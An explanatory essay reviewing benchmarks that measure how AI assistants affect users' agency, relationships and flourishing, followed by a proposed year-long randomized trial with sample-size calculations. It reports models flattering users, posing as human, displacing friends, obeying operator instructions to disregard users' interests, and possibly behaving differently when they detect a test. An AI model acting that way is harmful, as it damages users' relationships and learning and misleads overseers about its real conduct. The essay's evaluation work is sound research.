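Another model, o3, graded the answers. Each answer started with 10 points and lost some for every fault, down to 0. In one test, a statistics student wanted help understanding a puzzling result without a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her questions, suggested an experiment and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the result directly and scored 0, because its deductions totaled 18 points: 7 for giving the solution, 5 for leaving her nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for not helping her continue learning.

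Sturgeon and colleagues count refusing a relationship as support for agency, even though the user asked for it. They draw on a theory in which an agent must be distinct from her surroundings, and they think that getting too attached to an assistant threatens this. They also worry that such relationships rest on misunderstanding and lead to overreliance. An assistant loses points if it accepts the role or promises something it can't do, such as checking in on the user unprompted.

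Some people would call the relationship harmless, and a product built as a companion might reasonably agree to it. On the preference version of the choice-centered conception, refusing denies the user what she wants. On the endorsement version, the verdict depends on whether she understands what she is asking for, which can't be judged from one message. A designer who holds the relational conception might approve of the refusal because the assistant can't be her friend.

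Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation, with 25% against 56% for Meta's. Both results probably come from a readiness to question users. A model that does this will leave a decision about quitting a job to the user, but it will also remind someone who gives up money for her love of palindromes how much she is losing. The test of value manipulation mostly rewards going along with the user. xAI's Grok models, which had a reputation for few guardrails, by contrast did well where following instructions helps and worst on deferring decisions and maintaining social boundaries.

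Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately chose strange values to avoid triggering the models' safety rules, but a sensible friend would also ask about strange values. When a user may have overlooked something, such as the money involved, OpenAI's newest Model Spec recommends mentioning it once. A low score for value manipulation is therefore weak evidence that a model manipulates anyone.

To check o3's grading, 468 online workers rated 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual workers' agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. So o3 is a reasonable substitute for a crowd of raters, but people differ a good deal about which answers support agency.

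The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced. Scores didn't always improve from one generation to the next. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scores models on seven dimensions of a good life. It takes most of its definitions from the Global Flourishing Study, which is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Six dimensions are the domains VanderWeele and Teubner use, and the seventh is faith and spirituality.

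The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Some have correct answers and come from sources such as professional licensing exams. Others describe a realistic situation and ask for advice, and language models playing experts grade the responses. They grade each response on every dimension they consider relevant, so advice about money can lose marks for its effect on someone's character.

The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root:

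S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7).

Scoring by geometric mean penalizes uneven results. A model that scores 80 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh has an ordinary average of 71 but a geometric mean of 66, and a zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100. Models were weakest on faith, character and meaning.

A high score for relationships shows that a model gives advice consistent with the research on friendship. The benchmark doesn't measure what people do with that advice, so an assistant could score very well and still take the place of the friends it encourages them to see.

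### EUDAIMONIA and HumaneBench

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test whether assistants encourage unhealthy closeness. With advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, they wrote a design code under which an assistant should be open about not being human, protect intimacy between people, and avoid prolonging conversations at the user's expense. The test covers nine forbidden behaviors, including inventing a personal life, flattering the user, saying "we" as if it were human, and offering itself as a replacement for human company.

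The 969 test messages come from conversations people had with ChatGPT. Researchers used 322 opening messages as they were and had models rewrite others to make a violation more likely. Seven annotators who tried to tell the real messages from the rewritten ones were right only 29% of the time, worse than guessing. Each message is checked only for behaviors that at least one of three older models showed in reply to it. The 3,147 checks therefore test a model harder than ordinary conversation would.

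Of 26 models, Grok 4.7 violated the smallest share of checks, 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6%. Grok 3, which came out 19 months before Grok 4.7, violated the most, 67.3%, so a company can improve quickly. More capable models didn't always do better, and giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to think made almost no difference. Across all models, the two most common failures were that the assistant didn't tell users it was an AI when they seemed to think it was a person, and that it offered itself in place of people.

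Models sometimes do well on a public test because their developers have prepared for it. Huang and colleagues therefore kept a second, private set of 229 conversations, each with two to five user messages. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, violating 20.1% and 24.0% of checks. Violation rates were higher partly because each check now covered several replies.

The code has a relational aim, but like OpenAI's rule on real-world ties, it limits what the assistant does without measuring anyone's relationships. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behavior that earlier research links to risk, not as proof that a user was harmed. They also treat the requirements as defaults that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role play.

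HumaneBench, a benchmark made by the company Building Humane Technology, combines both conceptions. According to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, its eight principles include giving people meaningful choices, enhancing their abilities instead of replacing them, and fostering healthy relationships. It has 800 scenarios, including one about a teenager worried about body image. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* says the company ran the scenarios under three conditions. All 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions. But ForkLog reports that 67% began to act harmfully when given a simple instruction to disregard people's interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably under that instruction.

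Companies that build products on another developer's model write its instructions, so the maker of a companion app could tell the model to keep people talking. HumaneBench gives some idea of which models would comply.

### Newer models and longer conversations

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned criteria from 26 sources into 809 yes-or-no checks and applied them to ten models from 2026. Another model played a teenager or an adult for up to six turns and tried to make the assistant fail. An assistant passes some checks by doing something good and others by avoiding something harmful. The table gives average pass rates for criteria from works discussed here.

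| Source of the criteria | Did the good thing | Avoided the harmful thing |
|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues (HumanAgencyBench) | 73% | 46% |
| Hilliard and colleagues (Flourishing AI Benchmark) | 80% | 54% |
| HumaneBench | 64% | 34% |
| VanderWeele and Teubner | 59% | 77% |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | 60% | 52% |
| All 26 sources | 69% | 53% |

We can't compare these figures with the original scores because the conversations and scoring differ. The rows for VanderWeele and Teubner and for Laukkonen and colleagues also each contain only one harmful behavior.

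Learning was the weakest area. Models showed the helpful behavior in 46% of conversations about learning and avoided the harmful behavior in only 16%. When a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. The models differed most on social relationships, where the worst avoided harmful behavior 17% of the time and the best 83%. Gemini 3.7 Flash told a user who felt unheard by their sister that it was a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

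Few people would defend that remark, but the essay is more debatable. The student asked for it several times, so the assistant eventually succeeded under the preference version of the choice-centered conception. It failed only if the target includes what the student learns or would endorse later. A developer must decide which target to accept before using any of these scores.

### What companies test before release

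Companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which are safety reports on new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of whether a model avoids content that breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. An updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, up from 50%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That estimate is based on how people talk to ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure whether they have fewer friends.

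OpenAI added tests for users under 18 in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of these tests, including emotional reliance. OpenAI trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. It draws the test cases from some of its most difficult real conversations and warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

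Anthropic's published tests, such as those in *Protecting well-being of users*, concentrate on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reports that on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions on its website, claude.ai. Another company using the same model with different instructions might therefore get worse results.

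These tests matter for people in danger, but we would learn little from them about the newcomer, who isn't in crisis or attached to her assistant.

### When a model grades a model

Language models grade nearly all these tests, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own. In EUDAIMONIA, Claude Opus 4.6 was both a judge and one of the models tested. Huang and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking barely changed. This is good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on Claude favouring its own answers, but all three judges could still share a bias, such as giving too much credit for a polite disclaimer.

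Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used models at almost every stage. Claude Opus 5 drafted the checks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers. Luna's sister model Terra came first both for doing good things and for avoiding harmful ones, and Luna came second on both. Those scores may be deserved, but a judge from another company would make them more convincing. When Luna judged 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of them, but this consistency doesn't rule out bias.

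Outside experts are a better check. On four HumaneBench criteria that several experts rated, Luna agreed with the majority in 83% of cases. The experts disagreed most about whether an assistant had helped someone learn, which is one of the main things a developer would want to know. In one group of checks on whether assistants intrude on people's planning, every model showed every harmful behavior. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to examine the criteria and the judging before blaming the models.

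Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. A trial with real users would avoid this problem.

### What the tests would miss about the newcomer

An assistant could pass most of these tests and still give the newcomer exactly the year she had.

| Test | What it rewards | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench | Guiding a student who asks not to be told the answer | She asked for the answer |
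| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Good advice about friendship | Whether she saw her friends |
| EUDAIMONIA | Not flattering her or posing as human | Evenings lost without any flattery |
| HumaneBench | Resisting instructions to ignore her interests | Losses that occur without such instructions |
| ImpactBench | Helping her think for herself over six turns | Whether she can still debug in December |
| System cards | Avoiding emotional dependence | Practical dependence |

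Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a check on support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous or learn better, and that a six-turn simulated conversation can't represent the slow loss of a skill. Longer simulations would still leave out what happens away from the assistant.

The tests are still useful for catching bad conduct before a release. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations in a day, and some conduct, such as disparaging a user's sister, can be recognized as bad without a year-long study. But someone also has to check whether the conduct that scores well in these tests leads to better lives.

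### A year-long trial

The most direct check would be to randomly assign people different versions of an assistant and follow them for a year. Shorter trials of this kind exist. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes one in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People given the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot.

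In the longer trial, one group could use an ordinary assistant and the other a version that asks each person in January which friendships and skills she wants to keep, offers hints if she wants to learn, and occasionally reminds her of her answers. Since both groups would have an assistant, the trial would measure the effect of the design, not of AI itself. Researchers could add a third group that gives up AI, but few people would agree to that for a year, and those who did would be unusual.

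Questionnaires alone wouldn't be enough. VanderWeele's includes questions about whether people are content with their friendships and whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would want. If the newcomer gets used to seeing fewer people, she could give the same answers in December as in January. Ruan and colleagues recommend combining such questions with records of what people do, and adding safeguards so that a gain in one part of life can't hide a serious loss in another. They haven't yet tested their framework in the field.

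For this trial, the measures might be:

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Unassisted skill | Every three months, each person spends an hour on new problems without the assistant |
| Contact | For one week in each quarter, she notes whom she saw or rang, who got in touch first, and who asked whom for help |
| Friends' reports | Two friends she names say, if they agree to take part, how often they hear from her and how close they feel |
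| Flourishing | She answers the questionnaire at the start, middle and end |
| Help received | She reports whether she got her tasks done and how long they took |
| Her own judgment | She says whether she would choose the year again, before and after seeing her results |

A skill test for programmers should include fixes that look right but aren't, because newcomers need to be able to recognize them. Paying for correct answers would discourage people from skipping hard questions. People would get some practice from taking the tests, but this would affect both groups equally.

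The diary has to record who made contact, so that researchers can recognize a loss like Ana's, whose friends stopped asking her for favours.

Researchers should ask a user twice how her year went, because people forget what their lives were like. Suppose she first says it went well. They could then show her what she wrote in January, her diaries and her skill scores, and ask again. If her answer stays the same, that is much better evidence of endorsement than a rating of 9 out of 10. If it changes, her first answer left out something she cares about. Researchers should not show her these records until the end of the year, since seeing them in June might prompt her to call a friend and so change the outcome.

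The two conceptions could lead to different verdicts on the same trial. Suppose people given a new version of an assistant see friends one more evening a month than people with the ordinary version, but find it more annoying, and most would prefer the ordinary one even after seeing their results. A relational designer could count the trial as a success, while a choice-centered designer would probably drop the new version or make it optional. Researchers should say in advance which outcomes they will treat as most important, so that nobody can pick the most favorable ones afterwards.

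### How many people it would take

Small effects need large trials. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means a four in five chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

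| Difference to detect | People per group | If 40% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 390 | about 650 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 | about 2,610 |
| 0.05 | about 6,270 | about 10,450 |

Halving the effect a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is about the size of the fall in loneliness when Americans gave up AI for two weeks. An average effect of 0.05 could still matter, because it could mean that one user in ten changes by half a standard deviation while the others don't change at all.

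Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring everyone at the start. If January and December scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the January scores multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. About 800 people per group would then be enough to detect an effect of 0.10, before allowing for dropouts.

Other choices increase the numbers. One is assigning whole groups of friends or colleagues, as Ana's case requires. People in a group resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

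1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of the group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so a trial that needed 1,570 people per version now needs about 2,270, in some 227 groups. Testing two main outcomes instead of one also calls for a stricter threshold. At 2.5% for each, 1,570 becomes about 1,900.

These samples are large for a university, but a company with a billion users could fill even the two groups of 10,450 with about one user in 50,000.

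### Whose idea of a good life

Any summary score needs weights, and people disagree about them. Hilliard and colleagues started from VanderWeele's domains and added faith, partly because research by the Barna Group found that people with an active church life tend to flourish. VanderWeele himself regards religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its main components. Because Hilliard and colleagues multiply the seven scores, a model that handles religion badly gets a low total even if its user is an atheist. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) goes further and judges AI by the standards of a single religion. That may suit a church choosing an assistant, but not a company setting one default for everybody.

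Averaging people's opinions doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on who is asked. Petrova et al. (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) found that a model's rank can change substantially with the age of the raters. Raters called 65% of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when judging the overall winner. People may find it hard to judge these qualities from a conversation, which is another reason to look at what happens afterwards.

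A trial can report each outcome separately, rather than as a single total, and let readers weigh them. The questions also need checking, since eating dinner alone may be a sign of loneliness in Lyon but normal for a night-shift worker in Osaka. Iranmanesh and colleagues had 57 people from 37 countries check whether they recognized situations set in their own regions. Researchers could test diary questions the same way before using them abroad.

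### Privacy, and who would run it

The trial would collect sensitive information about participants and their friends, but no single organization needs to hold all of it. A company could assign the versions and record how much people use them, while a university kept the diaries, skill scores and friends' reports. They could link the records by a code, without the company seeing the university's data. Friends should be able to refuse without the participant finding out, because otherwise they may feel obliged to agree.

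Anthropic set a partial precedent for this cooperation when it let three outside research groups design their own studies, each of about 250,000 Claude conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers saw only totals for each category, and Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it couldn't stop the groups from publishing results it disliked.

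The arrangement also made errors hard to catch. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and a badly worded question could make those categories misleading. Nobody could read the conversations to check. The three groups also observed ordinary use without assigning people to different versions of Claude, so they couldn't measure Claude's effects.

A trial that compares versions of an assistant has to involve the company that makes it, because only the company can change the assistant. But the company shouldn't run the trial alone, since it would lose money if people used the better version less. An independent team should choose the outcomes to measure, publish the plan before the trial starts, and have a contractual right to publish whatever it finds. The team should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly coming to harm.

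Companies replace their models every few months, so a trial of one model would be out of date before it ended. The team should instead test a feature that can carry over from model to model, such as the question in January. Public funding or a legal requirement may be necessary, because a company gains little from learning that its popular assistant causes people to lose friends. Paying 5,200 participants $300 each for the year would cost about $1.6 million, plus the cost of staff. The Global Flourishing Study, which also follows people over time, is a $43.4 million project.
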